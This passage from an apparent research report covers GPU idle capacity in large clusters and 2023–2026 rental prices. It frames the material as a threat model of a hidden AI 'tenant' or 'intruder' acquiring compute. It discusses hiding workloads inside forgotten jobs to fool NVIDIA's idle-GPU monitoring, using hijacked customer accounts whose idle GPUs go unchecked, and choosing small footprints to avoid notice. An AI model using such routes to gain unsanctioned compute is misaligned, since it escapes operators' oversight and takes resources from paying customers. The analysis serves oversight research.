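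Alibaba credits SpotGPU with the whole rise, which is probably too generous. The two percentages describe the same jobs with and without the spot jobs, not the cluster before and after SpotGPU. Some of the spot jobs would presumably have run at high priority if Alibaba had offered nothing cheaper. The cause of the rise makes no difference to a would-be intruder. In a cluster of 155,410 GPUs, a rate of 93% leaves about 10,900 unassigned, including roughly 1,300 H20s. The H20 row in the table of large jobs implies over 4,000 free H20s, though that count probably treats GPUs running spot jobs as free because a high-priority job can take them.

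The outside analysis, *Ineffective Occupancy*, points to far more slack. It found that jobs used only 43.4% of the GPU-hours the cluster supplied, which is hard to reconcile with an allocation rate of 93%. Many of Li's co-authors work at Alibaba and could measure allocation directly, so the 93% figure deserves more weight, but outsiders have not been able to reproduce it from the published logs. *Ineffective Occupancy* also found that 52.7% of placements never became ready to compute even though the machine had enough GPUs, but that is a share of placements, not of GPU-time.

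*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined an older set of Alibaba logs, which cover a cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024 and show more clearly what happens to spot jobs. High-priority jobs evicted about half of all spot jobs on average, and the eviction rate ranged from 2.3% at quiet times to 93.5% between 10 a.m. and noon. A hidden workload submitted as a spot job could therefore have run through most nights and lost its GPUs by late morning. If submitted at high priority, it would have kept its GPUs but used some of a department's quota.

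That cluster had free GPUs and long queues at the same time. The scheduler had assigned only 74% of the A100s and 68% of the H800s, yet the median eight-GPU job waited 4.8 hours. Even with that many GPUs unassigned, an intruder who took a whole free server would probably have displaced another user. In the 2025 logs, the median job waited only one second, although that median includes many small jobs.

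Alibaba has a financial reason to keep closing these gaps. Duan and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts each department's demand and adjusts the number of spot jobs to match. They estimate that it earns about $460,000 a month, or roughly $44 per GPU, in a cluster of that size. Alibaba also runs a routine program that moves jobs between servers to empty the part-full ones. In a replay of two months of logs, it cut the number of part-full servers by 20.2%. The scheduler would eventually assign a new job to any leftover GPU that an unrecorded program was using.

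### How long GPUs stay idle

Averages over a whole cluster don't show how long any one GPU stays free. *ModelLess*, a study from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, does show this for 1,100 H20s that serve rarely used models. The results depend heavily on how long a service must go without requests before the simulation releases its GPUs:

| Quiet period before release | GPU-time freed | Median gap | Freed time in gaps of an hour or more | Owner returns, per GPU per day |
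|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 29 seconds | 54% | 194 |
| 60 seconds | 47.8% | 62 seconds | 59% | 99 |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 4.8 minutes | 74% | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 29 minutes | 90% | 2.8 |

A borrower can't tell when a gap starts whether it will be one of the few long ones that make up most of the idle time. But it can wait until a GPU has been idle for half an hour, as in the last row, and still get more than a quarter of all GPU-time with about three interruptions a day. Across 1,100 GPUs, that equals nearly 300 GPUs running continuously.

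Work on idle GPUs has to tolerate interruptions. Long gaps suit answering prompts one at a time, processing a batch of documents, running agents that can pause, and small training jobs that save their progress often. Loading DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the first time would take up a quarter to a third of a one-hour gap. Training across many servers would be nearly impossible, because the job would stop whenever any one server's owner returned.

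Ant Group also tested a borrower on a real server with eight H20s of the larger, 141-gigabyte version. The owner was a search service that used four of the GPUs and received 336 requests in about four hours. Whenever the service had been idle for 30 seconds, GLM-5.2, a large language model, took over all eight GPUs. New search requests interrupted the model 41 times, but it still completed 375 long requests and wrote about 1.5 million tokens. A single server can therefore run a capable model using only the time when another service is idle.

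This borrower had the platform's full cooperation. The platform moved the owner's model into the server's main memory, where the two models' data took up about 1.5 of its 2 terabytes, and could bring a large model back in about four seconds. Unless an uninvited program controlled the platform's software, the owner's model would still fill the GPUs. The program could shut that model down instead, but restarting a large model takes over four minutes. In the simulation, restarts that slow left only about 8% of GPU-time available, because lending out more would have made too many customers' requests time out. Even with the platform's help, about 12% of the search service's requests waited more than two seconds for the first word of an answer.

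The percentages in the simulation are upper limits because it assumes that all of a service's GPUs go idle together and that a borrower can use any of them, wherever they are. Ant Group also selected services with little traffic, so busier services would leave less idle capacity.

About 3,000 other GPUs in the same study had no customer traffic. Ant Group keeps models loaded on them in case it needs to return to an older version or run a test, and they sit idle except during automatic health checks. These may be the most attractive GPUs for an intruder in any of the published logs, because no customer would notice a delay. However, the health checks might reveal one, and the loaded models still occupy memory.

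### Who looks for idle GPUs

Idle GPUs that an intruder could use also cost the operator money, and some operators have begun to look for them. NVIDIA describes matching readings from each GPU in its own research clusters to the scheduler's record of which job held it, to trace idle time to a particular job and user. It counted a job as idle only after a full hour without GPU activity, because jobs often pause for legitimate reasons, such as loading data or saving progress.

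NVIDIA then showed researchers these figures on an internal website and built a program that ends idle jobs and reclaims their GPUs. Users can adjust the program's time limit if they expect their jobs to pause for longer. Another tool flags jobs that reserve a whole server but use only part of it. Together these measures cut the waste from about 5.5% to about 1%. These percentages count only jobs that leave their GPUs completely idle. According to the company, jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently are a more common problem, so GPUs that count as busy would still have plenty of unused capacity.

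Amazon started a similar effort after teams in its retail business went months without getting GPUs in early 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's retail business resolves internal GPU capacity shortage*. The resulting system, Project Greenland, tracks each project's GPU use and shares idle servers among teams. In a job advertisement for the team behind it, Amazon wrote that it had found 15% to 30% of its allocated GPU capacity idle. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division told its own engineers to use fewer AI chips so that customers could have them, according to a headline from The Information relayed in Newsquawk's *AWS (AMZN) reportedly told internal engineering teams to reduce CPU*.

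Operators can also remove idle time without asking users to explain it. Alibaba's Aegaeon system runs several rarely used models on one GPU, switching between them as they generate text. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba says new pooling system cut Nvidia GPU use by 82 percent* reports that Alibaba ran Aegaeon in production for several months.

Low utilization can therefore mean that there is spare capacity to exploit, or that the operator will soon look for that capacity. Which matters more depends on what the operator looks for. NVIDIA's program detects idle GPUs and ends the jobs holding them. If an intruder ran its own workload inside a forgotten job, the GPU would look busy and the program would not end the job. The coarse counter NVIDIA used would make this easier, since it registers even slight activity.

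The records that NVIDIA built to find waste are more of a threat to an intruder than the program that acts on them. Once every GPU's activity is tied to a job and a user, an unapproved workload must appear under somebody's name, where that person can see it. Someone still has to check. A researcher who runs hundreds of jobs might not notice an extra one on eight GPUs, but would find one on 1,000 GPUs harder to overlook.

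Such programs also reduce the supply of idle GPUs. If NVIDIA's percentages refer to GPU-time, a research cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have had about 550 in completely idle jobs before the clean-up and about 100 afterwards. The remaining 100 would be more than enough for a small footprint, but even the original 550 would have been too few for a medium one.

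## Rental prices: the glut of 2024 and 2025 and the shortage of 2026

Customers could easily rent GPUs in autumn 2025 but could hardly find any by March 2026. The clearest record of the change is the rental price of the H100, which many companies have rented continuously since 2023.

### The price of an H100, 2023 to 2026

The longest public price series accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells data on the chip industry and helps AI companies find GPUs to rent. For one-year contracts, it publishes the range that contains the middle half of the prices it collected. The table shows these ranges and their midpoints in dollars per GPU-hour.

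| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | – | 6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 | – | 5.78 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
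| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | Sold out | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | Sold out | – |

A customer who signed a one-year contract in early 2023 paid about $3.05 an hour. Customers who rented GPUs without a commitment paid far more. Barkr, which tracks the GPU resale market, puts the peak of those hourly rates near $8 in early 2024. Contract prices were already falling by then. They reached their low of $1.70 in October 2025, 44% below early 2023, and had recovered to $2.35 by March 2026.

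The April figure of $2.40 only returns the price to about its mid-2024 level, but the rise surprised the market because the chip is ageing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling steeply. By early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before.

### Why GPUs were plentiful in 2024 and 2025

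High prices in 2023 drew in new sellers. The software consultancy IntuitionLabs attributes the later fall in prices partly to this growth in supply, from a handful of hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) to more than two dozen specialist clouds. It also cites Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and does the same work as the H100 at a lower cost.

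Demand had also been temporarily high. *H100 prices are melting UP*, an article in the AI engineering newsletter Latent.Space, notes that the newsletter described a small burst bubble in October 2024. It places the bottom of the market after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model and many investors began to doubt how much computing power AI would need. Contract prices tracked by SemiAnalysis kept slipping until October 2025.

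Commentators at the time also attributed the fall in prices to companies reselling hours they didn't need from long contracts signed in 2023, and to smaller firms giving up on training their own models. How much either contributed is uncertain, but resale would have pushed prices down sharply. A company bound to a contract at $3 an hour owes the money whether or not it uses the GPU, so reselling the hour at $1.50 halves its loss. A provider that has to cover its costs can't match such a price for long.

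Providers had a similar incentive on a smaller scale, because an idle GPU earns nothing and loses value as newer chips arrive. Suppose a provider with 1,000 H100s can rent out 700 of them at $2.00 an hour or 900 at $1.70. The lower price brings in $1,530 an hour instead of $1,400. According to SemiAnalysis, many neoclouds chose lower prices before late 2025 to keep their machines rented. Hyperscalers also cut prices. Amazon reportedly lowered its H100 rate by 44% in June 2025, and the composite index, which gives hyperscalers extra weight, dropped from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July.

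### How the spare capacity disappeared

SemiAnalysis dates the turn to late 2025, when companies began using open-weight models much more. Older chips run many of these models well. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by the price-data company Ornn, estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Running the model on rented GPUs is cheaper still if the GPUs are always busy. Ornn also brokers GPU rentals, so it benefits when customers believe this, but the argument helps explain why H100 prices held up while Blackwell chips were arriving.

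Supply tightened in January 2026. Contract prices for two common types of computer memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud operators postponed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Meanwhile, AI agents and tools that generate images and video were using more computing power every week. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity during January and February, and by March SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time.

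The largest AI developers kept capacity away from everyone else by renewing their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters, which would otherwise have returned to the market, and by signing for new clusters years ahead. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), summarizes SemiAnalysis's later view that contracts of up to five years absorbed nearly all new capacity in 2026. The market for rentals under three years nearly came to a standstill.

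### Signs of scarcity other than the contract price

On-demand prices are slow to reflect scarcity because providers keep them the same for months, while the number of machines rented changes from day to day. The "sold out" entries in the table, which begin in February, are therefore a better indicator of scarcity than the unchanged prices of $2.20 to $3.00 in the months before.

SemiAnalysis tried to find eight nodes (64 GPUs) of H100s or H200s, and half of the providers it asked had none available. Customers who already had on-demand machines kept them even after prices rose, and some tenants divided their clusters and sublet the parts. On Amazon's cloud, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on spot terms, which are meant to be cheaper. Some of the biggest neoclouds had also stopped renting out single nodes, so a customer who wanted only eight GPUs had fewer providers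 to choose from.

Published price rises support SemiAnalysis's account of the shortage, which is colourful and comes from a company that arranges rentals and sells price data. Amazon raised the price of its reserved H200 blocks by about 15% in January 2026. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that the rate for H100 blocks then rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, also 15%.

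Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported from the company's message to customers:

| GPU | Old price per hour | New price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Some capacity was listed as available again later in the autumn. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that 30% of H100 listings in a catalogue of cloud offers were marked as available on 5 November, against 15% for the B200 and 10% for the B300. These are minimum figures, because many other listings give no stock status, and they count catalogue entries rather than chips. Providers that publish both spot and full-price rates were still selling spot time on the H100 and other chips of its age at a typical discount of 46%, which suggests they had hours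 they couldn't sell at full price.

### Why the indices disagree

An H100 had no single price in the autumn of 2026. These readings all come from within about five weeks of each other:

| Price per H100-hour | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bid by a buyer in Beijing (SMM) | 12 October | 15.3 yuan, or about $2.20 at seven yuan to the dollar |
| Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | 16 October | $2.74 |
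| Median of posted reserved prices (Sarı) | 2 November | $3.26 |
| Median of posted on-demand prices (EconoTimes) | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| Median of posted on-demand prices (Sarı) | Early November | $3.92 |
| Nebius, on-demand (Asianet Newsable) | From 1 October | $4.50 |
| Amazon, reserved blocks (Westenberg) | October | $5.97 |

The two EconoTimes rows come from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which doesn't name the indices behind them. The lower figure tracks completed rentals and gives more weight to large ones. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. Customers who rent in bulk usually negotiate, so one would expect the first figure to be lower.

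Sarı's medians also use advertised prices. He takes each provider's median for the month and then the median across providers, so a tiny marketplace counts as much as Amazon. He leaves out privately negotiated contracts, which matters because, as SemiAnalysis points out, customers rent most GPUs on contracts of six months or longer, at prices that never appear on a website.

SemiAnalysis built its one-year index to cover those contracts. Each month it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and checks their answers against transactions, including some it arranges itself. The index is probably the best public measure of what ordinary business customers pay, but outsiders can't inspect the survey answers, and the firm has a commercial interest in the market it measures.

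Every hour, the same firm's composite index collects at most one price from each hyperscaler, neocloud, marketplace and aggregator, and averages them with extra weight on the hyperscalers. It rejects implausibly large jumps and fills short gaps with the last accepted price. For the H100, it also blends in the contract survey. The composite did not reflect the start of the shortage, going from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026 while one-year contract prices rose 38%.

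Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes two other companies whose indices exchanges hoped to use for futures. Silicon Data aggregates hourly prices from around 100 sources and does not act as a broker. Ornn publishes what it calls settled hourly prices and matches buyers with sellers. CME planned futures tied to Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices, and ICE planned contracts on Ornn's, but regulators had approved neither. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for power and gas, announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips in time for a new weekly market report on 4 December. The assessments cover on-demand and interruptible rental in the United States.

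Ornn's figures are behind two conflicting press reports from October 2026. Both cite an article by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose crypto fund led a funding round for Ornn in June. The news site Asianet Newsable gives the rise in rental prices since January. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives different figures for what it describes as the same thing:

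| GPU | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, iXBT |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | Some increase | 9% |

iXBT seems to have reported the wrong quantity. According to Asianet Newsable, a16z also compared each chip's rent with what it would have been if the chip had lost value evenly over six years, and found rents 9% to 143% above that schedule. Those are exactly the lowest and highest figures in iXBT's list.

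The arithmetic for the H100 fits this explanation. If a chip rents for $2.00 in January, a six-year schedule would put it at $1.75 after nine months. If it actually rents for $2.70 by then, the price has risen 35% but is 54% above the schedule. The H200 figures don't fit, because a premium over a falling schedule should be larger than the price rise, and the premium is 143% while the price rise is 160%. The schedule for that chip may start from a different date or price. Asianet Newsable distinguishes the two quantities, so its figures are safer to use. In either version, the H200 more than doubled in price and the H100 rose much less.

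iXBT also describes the path of prices during the year, and here the disagreement with SemiAnalysis is more serious. The rents of most chips reportedly fell in the first quarter, and those of the H100 and B200 dropped about 23% below their January level. The investor Tunguz likewise has the B200 at a low on Ornn's index in early March, before it more than doubled in six weeks. Yet SemiAnalysis recorded a jump in contract prices in those same months and could hardly find a machine to rent. One possible reason is that hourly prices follow contract prices with a delay. Another is that once the main providers had sold out, the few short rentals still taking place came from cheaper sellers. Neither explanation is certain, but an index of hourly rentals was clearly a poor warning of this shortage.

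### Unused data centres and rising bids in China

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that China had built hundreds of AI data centres and that many stood unused. By the autumn of 2026, buyers there were raising their offers. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) is a price-reporting company that has expanded from metals into computing power. On 12 October, its *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* recorded a Beijing buyer offering 88,000 yuan a month for each of 16 to 32 H100 servers, about 1% more than the highest price in other regions.

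The two reports can both be true. The United States bars exports of the H100 to China, so a Chinese buyer who wants one can't simply use an idle data center full of other chips. We also can't tell from the older reports how many of the unused machines were still unused a year and a half later. The October rise was small, too. One buyer raised a bid on a day when all 19 of SMM's indices stayed flat.

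SMM's quotes for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with export rules, vary with the chip's memory. On a one-year contract, a server of eight H20s cost 43,000 yuan a month with 96 gigabytes per chip and 59,000 with 141 gigabytes. Only the 141-gigabyte server has enough memory to hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) quotes SMM's chief analyst for computing power as saying that Chinese prices are hard to compare because hardware specifications vary, deals are scattered and buyers rarely disclose what they paid. SMM launched a new index in November to address this.

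### Cheaper small clusters at the end of 2026

Prices for the newest chips began to fall in November. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, both Blackwell models, dropped 10% in a month. It was the first monthly fall on record for most contract types.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply and sees no weakness in demand. 凤凰网 lists three sources of that supply. A programme run by Nvidia and several partners is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short terms before it has found customers. Foreign customers had rented about 300 megawatts that now need new tenants because of new American export rules. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb is that 50 megawatts supports about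 24,000 GB300s, so those 300 megawatts would support about 144,000, although the actual chips may be other types.

The companies that own this last group of GPUs are mostly in Asia. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quotes Ronit Jain, head of the index company Liquid Compute, as saying that neoclouds with Chinese customers now have excess capacity and are trying to sell it to American buyers. His company's B300 index fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour.

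Other reports describe a sharper downturn. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarizes an article by The Information in which an executive at an inference company said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants had come to sell and 23% to buy, and some AI companies were trying to pass on capacity they had already leased. Those participants aren't a representative sample of the market, and the executive's figure may reflect only a few deals. SemiAnalysis also saw prices recover slightly in the last days before that report.

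Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out GPUs and wants to rent more, says that prices are still rising strongly for large clusters with fast networks, but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs whose users care less about network speed. He has an interest in high prices for large clusters, but SpaceX's own price list supports his claim about smaller blocks. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, citing SemiAnalysis, that SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also offering about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic had declined to keep, for around $5 an hour from early 2027. At the time of the offer, Ornn's price for the H200 was $6.53.

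A hidden tenant would most likely use the cheaper segment. A small or medium footprint is well under 5,000 GPUs and needs no fast network if it only runs separate copies of a model. The tenant would have to compete for the clusters that remain scarce only if it had a large footprint and needed its GPUs linked.

The market was still far from the glut of 2025. Even after the fall, renting a B300 cost 58% more than the $4.55 Jain gives for a year earlier. The cuts were also mainly to Blackwell chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that both H100 and H200 prices rose in the week to 28 November. It puts the B300 at $10.85, about 50% above Liquid Compute's figure from the same month, so the size of any fall depends a good deal on which index is used.

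### Sold out and idle at the same time

Cast AI's readings, which average 5% utilization, run to April 2026, when on-demand H100s had been sold out for three months. Utilization can be low during a shortage because rented GPUs can sit idle. During the glut, much of the idle capacity was machines that providers couldn't rent out. During the shortage, customers rented those machines and left many of them idle in their own accounts.

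Customers had good reason to keep renting GPUs they were not using. At $3 per GPU-hour, leaving a node of eight GPUs idle from Friday evening to Sunday evening costs $1,152. In 2025, a company could save that money by switching the node off and renting another on Monday. In March 2026, it might have found nothing to rent on Monday or for weeks afterwards, and $1,152 was a small price for avoiding that. Each customer who keeps an idle node leaves fewer machines for other customers, who then have more reason to keep theirs.

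Subletting is the most direct evidence that tenants had more GPUs than they needed, since a tenant cannot sublet a GPU it uses constantly. The AI companies' attempts to pass on their leases in November are further evidence of this. A provider's unsold machines can also be recorded as sold. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds* describes a $6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia can buy whatever capacity CoreWeave has not sold to other customers. Such a purchase is not evidence that anyone is using the GPUs.

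Nobody has measured how much of the slack moved this way. Cast AI's customers may not be typical, and SemiAnalysis's evidence of hoarding is a set of anecdotes from providers and buyers. AI developers that rent whole clusters for years may well keep them in heavy use.

The change from glut to shortage affected which route to a GPU was easier. In 2025, agents with money and an acceptable identity could have rented an idle machine from any of dozens of providers. In early 2026 they would have struggled to rent one at all, while intruders who took over a customer's account could have found idle GPUs that the customer was already paying for and used them without adding to the bill for GPU time. The intruders would have been safest with a customer that kept spare machines and never checked them. A customer that wanted to sublet its idle GPUs would first have had to check which ones were idle,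 and might have discovered the intruders' program.

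## Market arithmetic: whether a hidden tenant would displace others or move prices

An AI system that rents GPUs adds to market demand. It would have used idle machines during the glut of 2025, but taken machines that other customers wanted during the shortage of early 2026. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how noticeable the extra demand would have been in each period, though some of the inputs are guesses.

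### Who goes without when a new tenant arrives

Suppose a provider has 100 nodes, and its customers use between 85 and 97 of them each day. A new tenant that keeps one node all quarter displaces nobody, because two nodes are still empty on the busiest day. The provider earns a little more and has no reason to change its price. But if the other customers want all 100 nodes for one week, the tenant is holding a node that one of them would have used.

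Once demand exceeds 100 nodes, the outcome depends on how the provider sets its price. On-demand providers usually keep a fixed price for months, so a customer can't get a node by offering more. The tenant has to wait for someone to leave and then request the node before anyone else does. An AI agent could check for a free node every few seconds, which would help it get one first and leave some other customer waiting longer. Where customers bid against each other, the tenant has to outbid someone, and the customer least willing to pay drops out. The displaced customer sees only a "sold out" notice or a higher price.

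According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand providers cut prices when too many machines are idle and raise them when nearly all are rented and seem likely to stay rented. A hidden tenant in this part of the market would therefore reduce availability first and might never affect the price.

### How far one tenant could push the price

Where prices do adjust, two elasticities determine the effect. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which providers offer more. When a new tenant arrives, the price rises until the GPUs that other customers give up, plus any extra ones that providers find, are enough for the tenant. With both elasticities written as positive numbers, this gives:

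price change = added share of demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose customers rent 10,000 GPUs at $3.00 an hour, and a new tenant wants another 100, or 1%. If supply is fixed and the demand elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by 2%, to $3.06, and other customers give up 100 GPUs. If the supply elasticity is also 0.5, the price rises by only 1%, providers supply 50 more GPUs, and other customers give up the other 50. In a glut, providers will rent out empty machines at the existing price, so the tenant neither raises the price nor displaces anyone until those machines run out.

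This table shows how much prices would rise if demand grew by 1%. The elasticities in it are assumptions, because published measurements for GPU rental are hard to find.

| Demand elasticity | Supply fixed | Supply elasticity 0.5 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Research on the use of language models offers some guidance on demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary short-run price elasticities just above one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter (a service that gives developers access to many models), describes overall demand as inelastic (below one). It bases this partly on the heavy use of expensive models, which is weak evidence because those models are often better.

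Both works measure demand for tokens. Demand for GPU-hours should be less sensitive to price, because rent is only part of what a token costs. If rent makes up half the price of a token, a 10% rise in rent raises the token price by 5%. At a token elasticity of 1.1, customers would then use 5.5% fewer tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 0.55 for GPU-hours. The 50% share is only an illustration, but it makes 0.5 a reasonable central assumption. SemiAnalysis would probably choose a lower figure. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back.

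Supply could hardly respond within a quarter during the shortage. SemiAnalysis reported that by spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Still, supply wasn't completely fixed, because higher rents give tenants with idle GPUs a reason to sublet them.

### Ordinary price swings

These effects are small beside the market's usual movements. On Ornn's index, the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz (2026) describes this as a 114% surge in six weeks, or about 13.5% a week. He also cites a model OpenAI released on 23 April, so the period was probably closer to seven weeks and the weekly rise closer to 11.5%. If supply is fixed and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, a 13.5% rise in one week corresponds to nearly 7% more demand.

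Prices also moved outside that exceptional spring. The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then climbed again, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. EconoTimes reported that B200 rents rose 4.7% and B300 rents fell 5.7% in the week to 28 November. Prices on small marketplaces vary even more. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) tracked A100 spot prices on one of them, Vast.ai, for ten days and found that the median was only about 60% of the 90th percentile.

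Any effect a hidden tenant had on prices would last as long as it kept its GPUs, but averaging over many weeks would help detect it only if prices keep returning to a stable level. If each week's change is independent of the last, the changes accumulate, and typical moves of 5% a week become typical moves of about 18% over a quarter. A small, steady effect would then be harder to find over a longer period.

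### Whether new models cause the jumps

Tunguz links the B200's price surges to model releases, writing that every major release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with one. He gives a mechanism for one of these releases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which can take in longer texts and so needs the larger memory of Blackwell chips. He acknowledges that the correlation is imperfect and that supply shocks also affect prices.

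The match in timing is weak evidence because AI companies release models so often. If a major model came out every month, every price jump would follow a release within a month. Tunguz doesn't specify how soon a jump must follow a release or which releases qualify as major. Other things also changed that spring. Expensive memory was delaying new servers, and the largest AI developers were signing leases. If a developer rented more GPUs to prepare for a launch, its leases would raise prices before the public had used the model.

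Later prices also fit the explanation poorly. By October, the H200's rent had risen more since January than the B200's, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If new models needed the newest chips, the B200's rent should have risen more. New models may well have contributed to the increases, since people used AI services much more from the spring onwards, but nobody has separated their contribution from other causes.

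### What the three footprints would cost

The table gives the cost of a 91-day quarter at three H100 rates. Nebius's on-demand rate was $3.85 before its October increase and $4.50 after it, and EconoTimes reported a rate of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October.

| Footprint | GPU-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.85 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (8 GPUs) | 17,472 | $48,000 | $67,000 | $79,000 |
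| Medium (1,000 GPUs) | 2.2 million | $6.0 million | $8.4 million | $9.8 million |
| Large (100,000 GPUs) | 218 million | $598 million | $841 million | $983 million |

A small deployment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need H200 GPUs or better, and renting eight H200s would cost about $94,000 a quarter at Nebius's October rate.

Comparing these sums with revenue shows how large they are for a provider. Asianet Newsable reported that Nebius's AI cloud had revenue of $574.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. That is consistent with the company's results, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Nebius* (2026), which put revenue for the whole group at $582.3 million. StorageNewsletter also puts CoreWeave's revenue for the same quarter at $2.58 billion. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts revenue for the whole neocloud industry at $9 billion in the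 last quarter of 2025. The next table divides the cost at $3.85 by each of these figures.

| Footprint | Nebius AI cloud, Q2 2026 | CoreWeave, Q2 2026 | All neoclouds, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01% | 0.003% | 0.0007% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Large | 146% | 33% | 9% |

Even with no other customers, Nebius could have hosted the large footprint only if it charged far less than its list price. Renting that footprint for a year would cost about $3.4 billion. By comparison, Nebius disclosed four data centre deals averaging more than $1 billion with its second-quarter results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026).

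These percentages go out of date quickly. RTTNews' *Nebius Posts Narrower Loss In Q3* (2026) reports that Nebius's AI cloud revenue reached $973.8 million in the third quarter, which would lower the large footprint to 86% of that revenue. However, Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) reports that about $325 million of Nebius's revenue that quarter was nonrecurring. Excluding that amount, the large footprint would still equal about 130% of revenue. Part of the remaining growth came from higher prices, since Nebius's average price per GPU-hour rose by more than 20% in three months.

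### How many GPUs are for rent

The price formula needs the tenant's share of the whole rental market, but a published count of rentable GPUs is hard to find, if one exists. The closest figures are from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million of which were in operation. An H100-equivalent is computing power equal to one H100's peak arithmetic, whatever chips supply it. The large footprint would be about 0.6% of the H100-equivalents in operation.

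Most of that total is not on the market. Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count, and they keep part of it for their own products. Google, for example, says about half of its machine learning computing power goes to its cloud business, which also runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so it can't show how many are for rent. Much of the capacity that clouds do rent out is unavailable to newcomers because OpenAI, Anthropic and others hold it on long leases.

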